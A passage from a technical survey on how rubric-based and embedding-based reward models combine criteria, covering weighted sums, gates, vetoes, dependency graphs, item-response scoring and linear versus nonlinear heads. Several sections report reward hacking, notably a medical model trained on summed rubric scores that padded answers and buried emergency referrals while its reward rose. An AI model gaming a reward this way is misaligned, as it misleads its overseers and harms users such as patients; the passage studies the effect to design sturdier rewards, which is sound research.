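A reward model built from a language model may handle bundles poorly even if the language model handles them well. When a language model answers "A" or "B", the logit of each answer is a weighted sum of the entries in the final hidden state, much like a reward score. But that hidden state comes from a prompt containing both options, so the value of one can depend on the other, as it did for Buchanan and Foster's investments. A reward model usually reads each response separately, so its score for one does not depend on the competing response. Its head also learns from people's comparisons, whereas the weights behind "A" and "B" come from the language model's own training.

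Gilg and colleagues' probe is a better stand-in for a linear reward head, because it scores one text at a time with a linear head on a frozen backbone. A test could have the probe score four prompts that ask for a poem, a design for a sea creature, both, or neither. The model's own choices between the four would show what interaction the probe should reproduce. If the probe missed it, retraining the head on some combinations of requests and testing it on others would show whether the hidden state contained the missing information.

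## Reward failures caused by adding up separate scores

Many reward systems do not score a response in one step. They use a rubric, a list of weighted criteria, and a judge (usually another language model) decides for each criterion whether the response meets it. The reward is then a weighted sum,

$$R = w_1c_1 + w_2c_2 + \dots + w_Kc_K$$

where $c_k$ is 1 if the response meets criterion $k$ and 0 if it doesn't.

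This is a different object from a linear head on the embedding of a whole response. Both are weighted sums, so both can capture an interaction only if it is already in their inputs. But a joint embedding can contain combinations of outcomes, whereas each verdict concerns a single criterion. A rubric sum is therefore additive in its criteria by design, like a sum of separate embeddings, unless someone writes a criterion for the combination, such as "gives the correct number and the correct unit". That criterion does the job of a product coordinate. (The judge reads the whole response, so a wrong dose might also affect its verdict on clarity. The reward would then depend on combinations, but only by accident.)

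### Compensation and double payment

Suppose a rubric for a question about a drug gives 0.4 for the right dose, 0.3 for listing the side effects and 0.3 for clarity. A clear answer with a full list of side effects and the wrong dose scores 0.6. An answer that gives the right dose in one badly worded line scores 0.4. Points on the lesser criteria have made up for failing the most important one. A list of side effects and a clear style are worth much more when the dose is right, and the sum misses this complementarity.

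Changing the weights to 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2 puts the two answers in the right order, but the reward still doesn't capture the interaction. Listing the side effects adds 0.2 to the score whether the dose is right or wrong.

Adding scores causes the opposite error when criteria are substitutes. Suppose the rubric has two criteria for side effects, "warns about nausea" and "mentions an upset stomach", each worth 0.3. One sentence that meets both scores 0.6. If the second criterion adds nothing once the first is met, the true interaction is −0.3, and the sum counts the same information twice.

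Yang, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Criteria Matter*, give an example of each error with equal weights. An answer that gets the capital of France wrong beats a correct one because the wrong answer has a heading and a friendly closing. A response that explains the benefits and drawbacks of longer hours loses to one whose single recommendation meets three overlapping criteria. They propose having a language model compare every pair of criteria for importance, then deriving the weights from its answers. These weights ranked responses better than equal weights on six benchmarks.

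The result is still a sum, so the first error can return. Suppose one essential criterion wins its comparison with each of $K-1$ minor ones, which all tie with one another. Its weight is then $\alpha$ times that of each minor criterion, where the designer fixes $\alpha$ in advance. It outweighs all of them together only if $\alpha > K-1$, so a long enough list of minor criteria can always compensate for failing it. Overlapping criteria are also a problem, because if the model judges two copies equally important, they get similar weights, and this step does not split a single weight between them.

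Other researchers deal with overlap directly. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* (2026) removes redundant criteria and adjusts the weights so that highly correlated ones do not dominate. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026), in which a language model writes criteria in several roles, removes only exact duplicates. It keeps similar criteria because agreement between roles can indicate that a point is important. That agreement is a good reason to give the point more weight, but counting paraphrases seems a crude way to decide how much.

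Correlation between scores also doesn't reliably show whether outcomes are complements or substitutes. Answers with the right number usually have the right unit, so the two verdicts will be strongly correlated even though the number and the unit are complements. Lowering their weights because of this correlation would treat them as substitutes.

### How training exploits a sum

These errors matter more once a language model is trained on the reward, because training reinforces whatever earns points most easily. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) measures this effect in medicine. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a four-billion-parameter language model, on a weighted sum of rubric criteria, then scored it in two ways on HealthBench, a set of health conversations. "Coverage" uses criteria specific to each conversation, similar to those in training. "Appropriateness" uses criteria written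 by practising clinicians and not used in training, such as whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly. A language model applied both sets of criteria.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, but appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained model's answers were about four times as long. Given only "My baby has a fever", it wrote 10,900 characters and failed both of the clinicians' criteria, one of which was that the answer should not bury the referral in verbose text. When two other models compared medical answers without seeing a rubric, one preferred the untrained model's answer in 66% of pairs and the other in 94%.

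The researchers detected the incentive before any training by editing the model's answers to 300 clinical cases and measuring how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the summed reward by 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9. An answer could therefore omit the recommendation, name a relevant item and still receive a much higher reward.

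The length of the answers was a symptom of the failure rather than its cause. Answers that were 42% shorter still scored only 27.1 on appropriateness. Reweighting the sum gave a score of 25.3, whereas judging the criteria together helped. Fine-tuning on example responses from the same collection, without a reward, raised appropriateness to 66.3, so the training data were not the cause either.

| How the reward combines the criteria | Appropriateness | Coverage |
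|---|---|---|
| No training | 54.1 | 26.6 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 |
| Groups of unchanged criteria, each all-or-nothing | 34.9 | 33.8 |
| One overall score for the whole list | 36.7 | 34.9 |
| Rewritten groups with failure clauses (ProRubric) | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| ProRubric with a single group | 36.9 | 33.5 |

The researchers' method, ProRubric, sorts the criteria into two to five groups that follow the stages of a medical consultation. A group counts only if the response meets all of its criteria and does not trigger its failure clause, such as "delays urgent care". This changes how much each improvement is worth. If the chances of meeting the criteria in a group are independent, raising one of them increases the expected reward in proportion to the product of the others. Suppose a model gets the dose right 20% of the time and manages side effects and clarity 90% of the time each. In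 a single group with a weight of 1, each point gained on the dose is worth $0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.81$, and each point gained on clarity is worth only $0.2 \times 0.9 = 0.18$. In the original sum, they are worth 0.4 and 0.3.

These experiments do not show that multiplication helps, because the judge reads a whole group of criteria and returns one verdict, and no formula multiplies separate verdicts. A single overall score for the list, with no all-or-nothing rule, did just as well, and so did a version of ProRubric with partial credit for each group. The researchers do not claim that strict conjunction is the better rule. In all the successful versions, the judge considers criteria together, which resembles the advantage of embedding a bundle as one text.

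Even the best of these rewards left appropriateness about 17 points below the untrained model's score. They still add the groups together, so extra material still earns points. ProRubric's answers averaged 9,800 characters, up from 3,000 before training.

Training on summed scores lowered appropriateness by 11.2 points in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised it by 16.0 in writing, which the researchers could not explain. In science, grouping the criteria without rewriting them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5. The wording of the criteria therefore matters as well as how their scores are combined, at least where each criterion requires a real derivation.

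### Gates and vetoes

A gate is a more selective remedy than grouping. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) labels each criterion "essential" or "additional" and computes a weighted sum of the scores. The gate then sets the reward to zero if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. If the dose is essential in the drug example, the padded answer with the wrong dose gets 0, while the answer that gives only the correct dose keeps its 0.4.

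Oddly, the second threshold gives no reward to a response that scores 0.9 on each of two essential criteria, while a response that scores 0.5 on one and 1 on the other keeps its reward.

Yu and colleagues tested the whole system on questions about images. Across 15 benchmarks, the average score rose from 73.5 before training to between 77.7 and 78.2, depending on the training data. Training only on checkable final answers raised it to between 76.4 and 77.4. The system also changed how the judge checks each criterion and rescaled the scores, so it isn't clear how much of the gain came from the gate.

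A veto cancels reward when a response uses a known trick to earn it. *CARE* (2026) multiplies the weighted score by zero if a response violates any of its constraints against such tricks. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) cancels an image's positive preference reward when a detector finds a known exploit. It leaves negative rewards unchanged and gives no bonus for avoiding the exploit. If the exploit only subtracted 0.5 from a sum, a model could make up for it by earning 0.6 elsewhere, and a model could also game a bonus for avoiding the exploit. A veto prevents both, but it depends entirely on the detector.

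### Graphs of dependence between criteria

Some criteria depend on others without being worthless when those fail. Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, represent this with a graph. A language model draws arrows from each condition to the criteria that depend on it. If the condition fails, a dependent criterion keeps 60% of its credit for a weak prerequisite, 20% for a strong one, and none if the condition determines whether the criterion applies at all. With uncertain verdicts, the adjusted score of criterion $i$ is

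$$\hat q_i = p_i \prod_{j} \big[\hat q_j + (1 - \hat q_j)\lambda_{ji}\big]$$

where $p_i$ is the judge's own score for the criterion, the product runs over its conditions $j$, and $\lambda_{ji}$ is the fraction that it keeps if condition $j$ fails. The reward is the weighted sum of the adjusted scores.

The table applies these rules to the drug answers. In the graph, the right dose is a strong prerequisite for the side effects and a weak one for clarity. The last row shows the interaction between the dose and the side effects when the answer is clear.

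| Answer | Sum | One all-or-nothing group | Gate on the dose | Graph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong dose, side effects, clear | 0.6 | 0 | 0 | 0.24 |
| Right dose only | 0.4 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Right dose, clear | 0.7 | 0 | 0.7 | 0.7 |
| All three | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Interaction | 0 | +1 | +0.3 | +0.24 |

Every alternative to the sum creates complementarity, but the all-or-nothing group creates so much that an answer that gives only the correct dose scores no higher than a dangerous one. Additive scores have an advantage here because they give partial credit. Group relative policy optimization, a common training method, samples several responses to a prompt and learns from the differences in their rewards, so it learns nothing when they all get zero. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, about two thirds of the sampled sets had identical rewards when all criteria were in one group.

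Lv and colleagues found a similar problem with strict rules. They trained two language models with each reward and averaged the results over benchmarks for medicine, writing and law.

| Reward | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | 66.4 | 66.6 |
| Same graph, no credit if a condition fails | 64.0 | 64.1 |
| Graph with partial credit | 72.6 | 73.9 |

The strict version did worse than the sum, although all-or-nothing groups beat a sum in the medical experiment. One likely reason is that the strict graph computes its result from separate verdicts, so one mistake about a condition cancels everything that depends on it. With the grouped rubric, the judge answers a single question. The two experiments also measure success differently. Lv and colleagues use benchmarks that are themselves rubrics, while the medical experiment uses criteria kept out of training.

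Judging errors accumulate quickly when scores are multiplied. Yu and colleagues report that their trained judge is right about 95% of criteria. If its errors were independent, it would judge all of 12 criteria correctly only 54% of the time ($0.95^{12}$). A perfect response would get zero from a strict product in almost half of all cases, but would lose only about 5% of its score on average under a sum. In *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a judge assessed each of ten solutions ten times, and its verdicts on single criteria agreed 98.3% of the time. This consistency makes additive scores stable, though a judge can repeat the same mistake.

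Lv and colleagues added each condition to the text of the criterion that depends on it, then used an ordinary weighted sum. Averaged over both language models, this raised the score from 66.5 to 70.2, compared with 73.3 for the graph. The weighted sum therefore achieved over half of the graph's gain once its inputs included the combinations.

It also mattered which criteria the arrows connected. On the medical benchmark, rewiring them at random gave 55.8, slightly below the sum's 56.7. The average medical rubric had 11.5 criteria and 10.9 arrows, which is fewer than one arrow for every five pairs of criteria. If few arrows are missing, most pairs do not need an interaction. Human annotators judged about 92% of a sample of arrows valid, but they did not look for missing ones.

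These graphs can only reduce credit when a condition fails, so they can represent complementarity between desirable criteria but not substitution. Lv and colleagues acknowledge that the graphs do not cover alternatives or mutually exclusive criteria. A response would therefore still earn double credit for nausea and an upset stomach, and it would still be rewarded for telling a patient to take a daily tablet both in the morning and in the evening.

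A more general rule has existed in decision theory for decades. *The Choquet integral for the aggregation of interval scales* (2008) describes a generalisation of the weighted sum that gives a weight to every set of criteria, not just to each one. For two criteria with scores $x$ and $y$ between 0 and 1, it reduces to

$$\alpha x + \beta y + \gamma \min(x, y)$$

where $\gamma$ is positive for complements and negative for substitutes. It can represent vetoes, partial credit and double payment in a single formula. But meeting another criterion can never lower the total, so it cannot represent the two tablet instructions either. The number of weights also roughly doubles with each added criterion. Groups, gates and graphs are ways of choosing a few of the possible interactions by hand.

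### Equal weights and unequal gains

Additive rewards can also go wrong when the true value is a sum. Some judges return a continuous score instead of a yes or no, often the log-odds they assign to "yes". Suppose getting the dose right raises one score from −2 to +2, and being clear raises another from −10 to +10. With equal weights, clarity counts five times as much as the correct dose.

Fan, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking*, call the gap between the average scores of responses that meet a criterion and those that don't its reward gain. With Mistral-7B as the judge, the gains averaged 22 with a standard deviation of about 9. The difference in reward between two responses splits exactly into three parts:

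- what the difference would be if every criterion had the average gain
- the effect of unequal gains on the criteria that only one of the responses meets
- the remaining noise in the judge's scores.

The second part can help or hurt the judge's accuracy. The judge ranked 99.0% of pairs correctly when unequal gains favoured the better response, and 86.4% when they favoured the worse one.

When Fan and colleagues used the true labels to rescale every criterion to the same gain, the share of response sets that the reward ranked perfectly fell from 75.3% to 70.3%. Dividing by a small gain also magnifies that criterion's noise. Yes-or-no verdicts ranked only 31.4% of sets perfectly, largely because they produce many ties. Fan and colleagues raised the share to 77.2% by finding a typical low score and a typical high score for each set of responses and clipping everything outside that range. A model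 trained with this reward scored 52.2 on a writing benchmark, compared with 45.8 with the raw scores and 43.3 before training.

These results don't bear on complementarity or substitution, because the tests define the correct ranking by how many criteria each response meets. A judge with equal gains would still prefer the clear answer with the wrong dose.

### One quality behind many criteria

A different approach treats criteria as questions in an exam. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, assume that each response has a single underlying quality $z$ and that the chance of meeting criterion $k$ is

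$$P(c_k = 1) = F\big(a_k(z - b_k)\big)$$

where $b_k$ is the criterion's difficulty, $a_k$ is how sharply it separates good responses from poor ones, and $F$ is an S-shaped curve. The Rasch model from conjoint measurement is the special case with a logistic curve and every $a_k$ equal to 1. The reward is the quality that best explains the whole pattern of verdicts, together with a prior that keeps it from becoming extreme.

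Whether this method goes beyond a sum depends on the curve. With a logistic curve, responses always rank in the order of $\sum_k a_kc_k$, so the method only replaces the original weights. With the normal curve that Yazdani and colleagues chose, difficulty also affects the ranking. On medical prompts, the normal curve separated 83% of the pairs of responses that met the same number of criteria. The logistic curve with every $a_k$ set to 1 left all of these pairs tied. The normal curve lets the effect of one verdict depend on the others, but only as evidence about overall quality. It doesn't encode that a correct unit matters more when the number is correct, and it doesn't use the points that the rubric assigns for importance.

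The fitted quality explained between 73% and 85% of the statistical dependence between pairs of criteria. Most of the rest was between criteria with similar wording, where one would expect adding up scores to reward the same thing twice. However, these figures measure whether criteria tend to be met together, not whether meeting one changes the value of meeting another. Good answers tend to meet many criteria at once, much as people who like news read more than one newspaper.

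If one quality drives most of the verdicts on separate criteria, those verdicts rise and fall together, and almost any positive weights will rank ordinary responses in a similar order. This probably explains why sums work as well as they do. Training a model to maximize the sum can break this pattern by finding responses that meet the easy criteria and fail the important ones.

Compared with a reward that sums points, the item-response reward raised the share of criteria met by only 1.7 percentage points for Qwen3.5-4B, and changed it by −0.2 and +0.1 percentage points for two other language models. Each condition had one training run. This measure counts criteria separately, so it could also miss the kind of decline that appeared in the medical experiment.

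### Reward models with labelled heads

Some reward models compute separate scores from one embedding and then add them. The best-known is ArmoRM, which Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*, built on a frozen Llama-3 backbone with eight billion parameters. Nineteen linear heads predict ratings for attributes such as helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. A small network, the gate, reads the prompt and outputs 19 non-negative weights that add up to 1. The final score is

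$$R(x,y) = \sum_{i=1}^{19} g_i(x)\,\big[r_i(x,y) - \lambda_i\, r_{\text{verbose}}(x,y)\big]$$

where $g_i(x)$ is the gate's weight for attribute $i$ on prompt $x$ and $r_i$ is the score from its head. The subtraction removes each attribute's correlation with verbosity, since most of the heads would otherwise reward longer responses.

The gate can give safety a large weight for a risky prompt and a small one for a maths problem. But its input doesn't include the response, so all responses to the same prompt get the same weights. For any given prompt, the score is therefore additive across attributes, and one more point of correctness adds the same amount whether the response is clear or confusing. The gate can handle an interaction between something in the prompt and something in the response, such as the risk of a request and a refusal to answer it, but it can't make clarity count for more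 when the dose is right, because both are properties of the response.

ArmoRM still differs from a rubric sum, because each head reads a joint embedding. If head $i$ has weights $v_i$, the score for a given prompt is equivalent to a single linear head with weights

$$w(x) = \sum_i g_i(x)\,(v_i - \lambda_i v_{\text{verbose}})$$

The interaction between two outcomes in the response is $w(x) \cdot \delta$, which need not be zero. For instance, the correctness head alone could give credit only when both the number and the unit are right. The gate also lets the weights vary by prompt, whereas an ordinary linear head uses the same weights for every prompt. Nadaf therefore warns against treating ArmoRM as having one reward direction, though the software uses the average of the 19 heads as an approximation. Adding labelled scores thus rules out interactions between the attributes as the heads measure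 them, but not between the outcomes in the text.

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a benchmark of preference comparisons, while the ordinary Bradley-Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. ArmoRM was also trained on detailed ratings and additional comparisons, so the gain doesn't show how well it scores bundles of outcomes.

Transparency is the main argument for this design. Wang and colleagues imagine a model whose high score for a response comes 40% from helpfulness and 60% from length. Anyone who could see that split would notice the bias and could correct it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ENCORE*, go further and object to the gate itself, because a nonlinear network obscures how much each attribute matters. They use the same weights for every prompt and lower the weight of any safety rule whose ratings are spread widely across the scale:

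$$w_k = \frac{e^{-H_k/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{-H_j/\tau}}$$

Here $H_k$ is the entropy of the ratings for rule $k$, a measure of how evenly they are spread, and $\tau$ controls how much the weights differ. Across ten rules on one safety dataset, entropy had a correlation of −0.96 with a rule's accuracy in predicting human preferences. The weights are easy to inspect, but they measure how reliable each rule is, not how much it matters or how it interacts with the others. A rule that gave every response the same rating would have zero entropy and the highest possible weight, even though it couldn't distinguish between responses.

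Transparency also requires the labels to be accurate. An independent audit tested ArmoRM's 19 heads individually on 800 comparisons from a general dataset that mixes judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness, and only one head predicted people's choices well enough to pass. On RewardBench, whose comparisons isolate particular abilities, 17 passed.

The most useful test used pairs of responses that people had rated very differently on one attribute and similarly on four others. The verbosity head identified the more verbose response in 95% of the pairs that differed in verbosity, although it had agreed with only 39% of choices in the general dataset. For complexity, the figure rose from 38% to 86%, but the second figure is based on only 35 pairs. The verbosity and complexity heads seem to measure the attributes they are named after. The helpfulness head was right in only 67% of the pairs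 that differed in helpfulness, and four other heads did slightly better.

The audit also found a subtler form of double counting. Across 1,600 responses, the scores for helpfulness and correctness had a rank correlation of 0.94, even though the heads' weights mostly point in different directions. If the gate gives each score a weight of 0.3, whatever they have in common gets a weight of about 0.6. Wang and colleagues' correction removes this kind of overlap for verbosity, but not for any other attribute.

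## Nonlinear heads and retrained backbones

When a linear head on a frozen embedding misses an interaction, a nonlinear head can multiply the relevant coordinates, or training can change the backbone so that the embedding already contains their product.

Moving the linear head to a different layer is worth trying first because it adds no parameters. Li and colleagues gained 5.8 points of accuracy on a four-billion-parameter model by moving it from the last layer to an earlier one. The best layer was four below the top in the smallest model and twelve below in the two largest. They chose the layer by benchmark accuracy, but for bundles it would be better to choose it by the size of $\delta$ for the pairs that matter.

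### What a hidden layer adds

The most common nonlinear head is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), a small neural network with hidden units between the embedding and the score. With one layer of them, the score is

$$s(h) = b + \sum_k v_k \max(0,\; u_k \cdot h + c_k)$$

An MLP with three hidden units can solve the tablet example, because $a + b - 2\max(0, a+b-1)$ gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the four responses. A linear head cannot solve it because $\delta$ is zero, but an MLP can as long as the four responses have different embeddings.

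Decision trees can also represent interactions. LightGBM, a widely used program, sums many small trees, and a tree that splits first on $a$ and then on $b$ can give the bundle any value. But each split uses a single coordinate, and an embedding usually spreads an outcome over many, so trees may need many splits to approximate a direction that a linear head represents with one weight vector.

MLP and LightGBM heads take little compute to train. In *Reusing Embeddings* (Sun, Shen and colleagues, 2025), a typical three-layer MLP on a 2,048-dimensional embedding has just under 600,000 parameters, almost 300 times as many as a linear head. Training such an MLP on 10,000 examples and testing it on 4,000 took 28 seconds without a GPU, and LightGBM took 8 seconds. Fine-tuning the two-billion-parameter Gemma took 79 minutes on a GPU, even with LoRA, which trains only small low-rank changes to a network's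 weights.

The larger problem is that a more flexible head can't make up for comparisons missing from the training data. Suppose an MLP scores the shoes as $a + b + v\max(0, a+b-1)$, and the training data cover only three cases: no shoes, a left shoe alone and a right shoe alone. The hidden unit outputs zero in all three, so training never changes $v$. The pair then scores $2 + v$, with $v$ still at its random initial value. A linear head with an untrained product coordinate gave the pair a predictable score of 2.

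Optimising a language model against such a head makes the problem worse. If 100 bundles that no annotator saw are each truly worth 2, and their scores have independent errors with a standard deviation of 1, the highest score will be about 4.5 on average. A policy trained on the scores will learn to produce that bundle. Averaging ten separately trained heads would reduce the overestimate from 2.5 to about 0.8 if their errors were independent. Sun and colleagues found that ensembles of this size selected better responses with both MLPs and LightGBM, although the benefit shrank when fewer than 5% of the preference labels were wrong. An ensemble can't correct an error that all ten heads share, such as scoring every unseen bundle as the sum of its outcomes' separate values.

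### Comparisons between heads

Sun et al. (2024) ran more than 12,000 experiments with heads on frozen embeddings, but none of the heads was linear. They used about 40,000 prompts from each of two Anthropic datasets, Helpful and Harmless, and an existing reward model in place of human annotators. On embeddings from Gemma 2B, they compared an MLP trained with the Bradley-Terry loss, an MLP trained to classify each response separately as a winner or a loser, and LightGBM trained the same way. They judged each head by the quality of the response it picked out of 500. The classifiers usually did better, but the Bradley-Terry MLP did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong. These results concern the choice of loss and can't show what nonlinearity adds.

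The 2025 paper has no linear head either. It tests MLP and LightGBM heads on frozen embeddings against fine-tuned language models, using 500 to 10,000 comparisons. The heads matched a fine-tuned Gemma 2B on Harmless but fell behind on Helpful, where the fine-tuned model gained more from extra labels and from more accurate ones.

Other papers compare directly with a linear head, and their results conflict. *BaseReward* scores responses to prompts with images. *You Only Judge Once* (2026) scores several responses in one pass and also trains the backbone with LoRA. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) uses a language model's hidden states to predict value estimates for reinforcement learning rather than human preference.

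| Comparison | Linear | Best nonlinear | Worst nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| *BaseReward*, accuracy on VL-RewardBench | 71.2 | 76.5 | 69.1 |
| *You Only Judge Once*, average accuracy on six benchmarks | 64.0 | 64.8 | 60.5 |
| *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic*, correlation | 0.834 | 0.814 | 0.754 |

*BaseReward* concludes that the linear head did worst, but this is true on only one of its two benchmarks. On the other, VL-RewardBench, a four-layer head scored lower. The paper's most informative control is a head with two layers and no nonlinear function between them, which can represent the same scores as one linear layer. On VL-RewardBench this control gained only 0.5 points over the linear head, so most of the improvement there came with the nonlinearity. On the first benchmark, accuracy rose from 87.1 with the linear head to 90.0 with the control and 92.9 with the best nonlinear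 head, so half of the gain came without any change in what the head could represent.

The small gap in *You Only Judge Once* would be expected if the trained backbone had already built most of the useful combinations. *Reading Human Preference from Looped Transformer Internal States* (2026) reports a gap of about three points between a nonlinear evaluator and linear probes, but they also differed in training data and test pairs, so the gap cannot be attributed to the architecture. In *IntelliAsk* (2026), a head with attention over the last 50 tokens of a frozen model did better than an MLP. Such a head also has access to information that a single averaged embedding may have lost, which is a different advantage from being able to multiply outcomes.

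None of these comparisons measures an interaction, because they report only overall accuracy or correlation.

### Training the backbone

*Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) argues that a linear last layer does not prevent a reward model from capturing interactions, because the deep backbone can compute them first. This is right as a claim about capacity, and the algebra is simple. Suppose the pretrained embedding is additive for the shoes and the head has weights $w$. Training only has to move the embedding of the pair by

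$$\frac{8\,w}{\lVert w \rVert^2}$$

and leave the other three embeddings alone. Then $\delta$ equals this shift, and the interaction $w \cdot \delta$ is 8. For coffee and tea, the network can move the bundle by $-4w/\lVert w \rVert^2$ instead.

Both shifts lie along the same direction, which was a problem when the backbone was frozen because the head had to use one weight for both pairs. The retrained backbone sets the sign and size of the shift for each pair before the head applies that weight. All 4,950 interactions among a hundred outcomes could therefore use a single dimension, to the extent that the network can recognise each combination and learn its value from the data.

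*Regularizing Hidden States Enables Learning Generalizable Reward Model for LLMs* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2024) compares a nonlinear head on a frozen Gemma 2B with full fine-tuning. The table gives accuracy on held-out comparisons from the training collection and on HHH-Alignment, a separate test of helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness.

| What was trained | Same collection, 40,000 examples | Same collection, 400,000 | HHH-Alignment, 40,000 | HHH-Alignment, 400,000 |
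|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear head only | 63.9 | 63.8 | 68.6 | 66.4 |
| Head and backbone | 68.8 | 72.1 | 70.3 | 73.4 |
| Head and backbone, plus text generation | 71.5 | 73.2 | 78.7 | 79.8 |

Ten times as much data did not improve the nonlinear head on its own collection, while full fine-tuning gained 3.3 points. This head could already multiply coordinates, so a lack of interactions is probably not the main reason it fell behind. More likely, the pretrained embedding made some of the relevant outcomes hard to read. The gain from fine-tuning therefore does not measure how much people's values interact.

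When Li and colleagues trained on 15,000 curated pairs, unfreezing the backbone raised their result by 11 points, to 61.3%. But on their altered captions, a frozen linear head did as well as full fine-tuning with about a thousandth of the computing.

Full fine-tuning can damage features that the backbone learned in pretraining, because a new head starts with random weights and the first updates can push the backbone in arbitrary directions. Yang and colleagues reduce this damage by also training the model to generate the preferred responses (last row of the table). They report that this also made the reward model harder to exploit, both when selecting the best of many responses and in reinforcement learning. Another option is to freeze part of the network. *GRAM* (2025) found that this gained 2.6 points on RewardBench for an eight-billion-parameter model, but brought no similar gain at three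 billion and could lower accuracy on data like the training set.

A trainable backbone can also learn a feature that merely correlated with the right combination, such as answer length, and a policy would then exploit it. Even a linear head on a frozen backbone can learn such a cue. When Li and colleagues trained a linear head to prefer human captions to a model's captions of the same images, its accuracy on a general benchmark was 36%, below chance, because the two sets of captions also differed in author, length and style.

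Retraining the head on the policy's own outputs, labeled right or wrong by automatic checks, gave better results. When this head chose among candidate captions, the rate of captions that mentioned absent objects fell by 5.1 points. However, its accuracy on VL-RewardBench was only 61.5%, compared with 66.9% for the earlier head on the same backbone. For bundles, this suggests drawing at least some of the four-cell comparisons from the policy that will be trained, and not choosing a head by benchmark accuracy alone.

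### What training leaves in the embedding

Researchers freeze a trained reward model and fit probes to it to find out what preference training puts into an embedding. Wang, Huo and colleagues (2026) did this for harmlessness, helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity in *Probing Preference Representations*. Linear probes averaged 79.6% accuracy on GPM-LLaMA-3.1-8B, compared with 75.2% on a baseline built from the same language model. The largest gain was in harmlessness, from 80.4% to 90.9%. The paper describes its baselines as reward models too, so the difference may come from how the models were trained rather than from preference training itself.

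The results for the other properties are harder to interpret. Five reward models scored exactly 90.9% on complexity, which suggests that their probes always predicted the most common label. The probes were also trained briefly, with small learning rates and fewer than 100 updates (one pass through about 12,000 examples in batches of 128). Probes on one two-billion-parameter reward model scored 54.5% on harmlessness, against 68.7% for a baseline of similar size. Preference training might have removed the information, or the probes might not have been trained enough to detect it.

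*When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) makes a cleaner comparison by fitting the same linear probe to Llama reward models that differ in training method. The models were all trained on a weaker model's judgements, and the probe was then trained on the reference labels. The best method beat the simplest by 4.1 points on the original dataset and by 4.9 and 0.9 points on two others. Training can therefore change how much preference information a linear head can extract, even when the architecture and dataset are the same.

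These probes test single properties or overall preference, never a combination. A direct test would compute $\delta$ from the four cells before and after training. If training had built the interaction, $w \cdot \delta$ should move towards the value that people's choices imply, including on prompts not used for training.

Preference training rewards the network for getting the total right along the single dimension $w$, but not for keeping the components of that total separate. This can be a problem when the trained backbone is reused, because a second head with different weights may need a combination that is weakly represented or mixed with others. *Multi-Head ProbeRM* reuses a backbone in this way. It first adapts the network to preference pairs with LoRA, then freezes it and fits five linear heads to states from several layers. For a four-billion-parameter model, each head takes 30,720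 numbers as input. By the earlier count, that is enough to value every single outcome and every pair among 247 outcomes, compared with 90 outcomes for an embedding of 4,096 numbers. The real figure must be lower because neighbouring layers repeat much of the same information.

### Shared features and personal weights

Some reward models keep one backbone for everyone and give each person their own linear head. Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, write the score for person $p$ as

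$$s_p(x,y) = w_p \cdot \phi(x,y)$$

They learn the features $\phi$ from many people's choices, with a record of who made each choice. For a new person, they freeze the features and fit only that person's weights $w_p$, which takes a few comparisons.

Person $p$'s interaction is then $w_p \cdot \delta$, where $\delta$ is the double difference of the shared features, so the interaction is zero for everyone if $\delta$ is zero. Suppose a pharmacist gives the drug-dose responses the values 0, 1, 1 and 8, and the shared features record whether the number is correct and whether the unit is correct, but not whether both are. The best additive fit, shifted so that the response with neither correct is worth 0, is 0, 4, 4 and 8. Half-right doses get 4 instead of 1, and further comparisons from the pharmacist cannot fix this. If "both correct" were also a shared feature, the pharmacist could give it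 a weight of 6 and someone else could give it −2.

Whether training learns such a feature depends on the people who supplied the data. Suppose half of them have an interaction of +2 between two outcomes and half have −2. In a pooled model, these effects roughly cancel, so learning the product of the two outcomes does little to reduce the loss. A model with personal weights can reduce its loss by learning the product, because it can give the product a positive weight for one half and a negative weight for the other. But if only one person in a thousand has the interaction, learning the product barely reduces the loss, and the feature will be missing when a later user needs it.

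Barreto and colleagues also prove a bound on the gap between a model's loss on its training data and its loss on the whole population. With a fixed number of raters, part of the bound remains no matter how many choices each rater makes. For a fixed total number of choices, the bound is smallest with one choice per rater. Collecting one choice per rater is sensible for covering a varied population but bad for finding how outcomes interact for an individual rater, because one choice cannot show what B adds both with A and without it.

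Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis*, obtain the heads without learning new features. For each of 550,000 comparisons, they subtract the embedding of the rejected response from that of the preferred one, then find the directions in which these differences vary most. Each direction becomes the weights of a linear head, and a person's score is a weighted sum of the heads. All the directions together can express any linear head, but this "decomposed" reward model is still linear in the frozen embedding.

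Restricting the model to the leading directions, as Luo and colleagues did when they examined the top 100, can lose interactions that the embedding contains, because the combinations found by probes tend to lie in directions with little variance. The rule for personal weights may lose more:

$$k_i = \frac{e^{-L_i}}{\sum_j e^{-L_j}}$$

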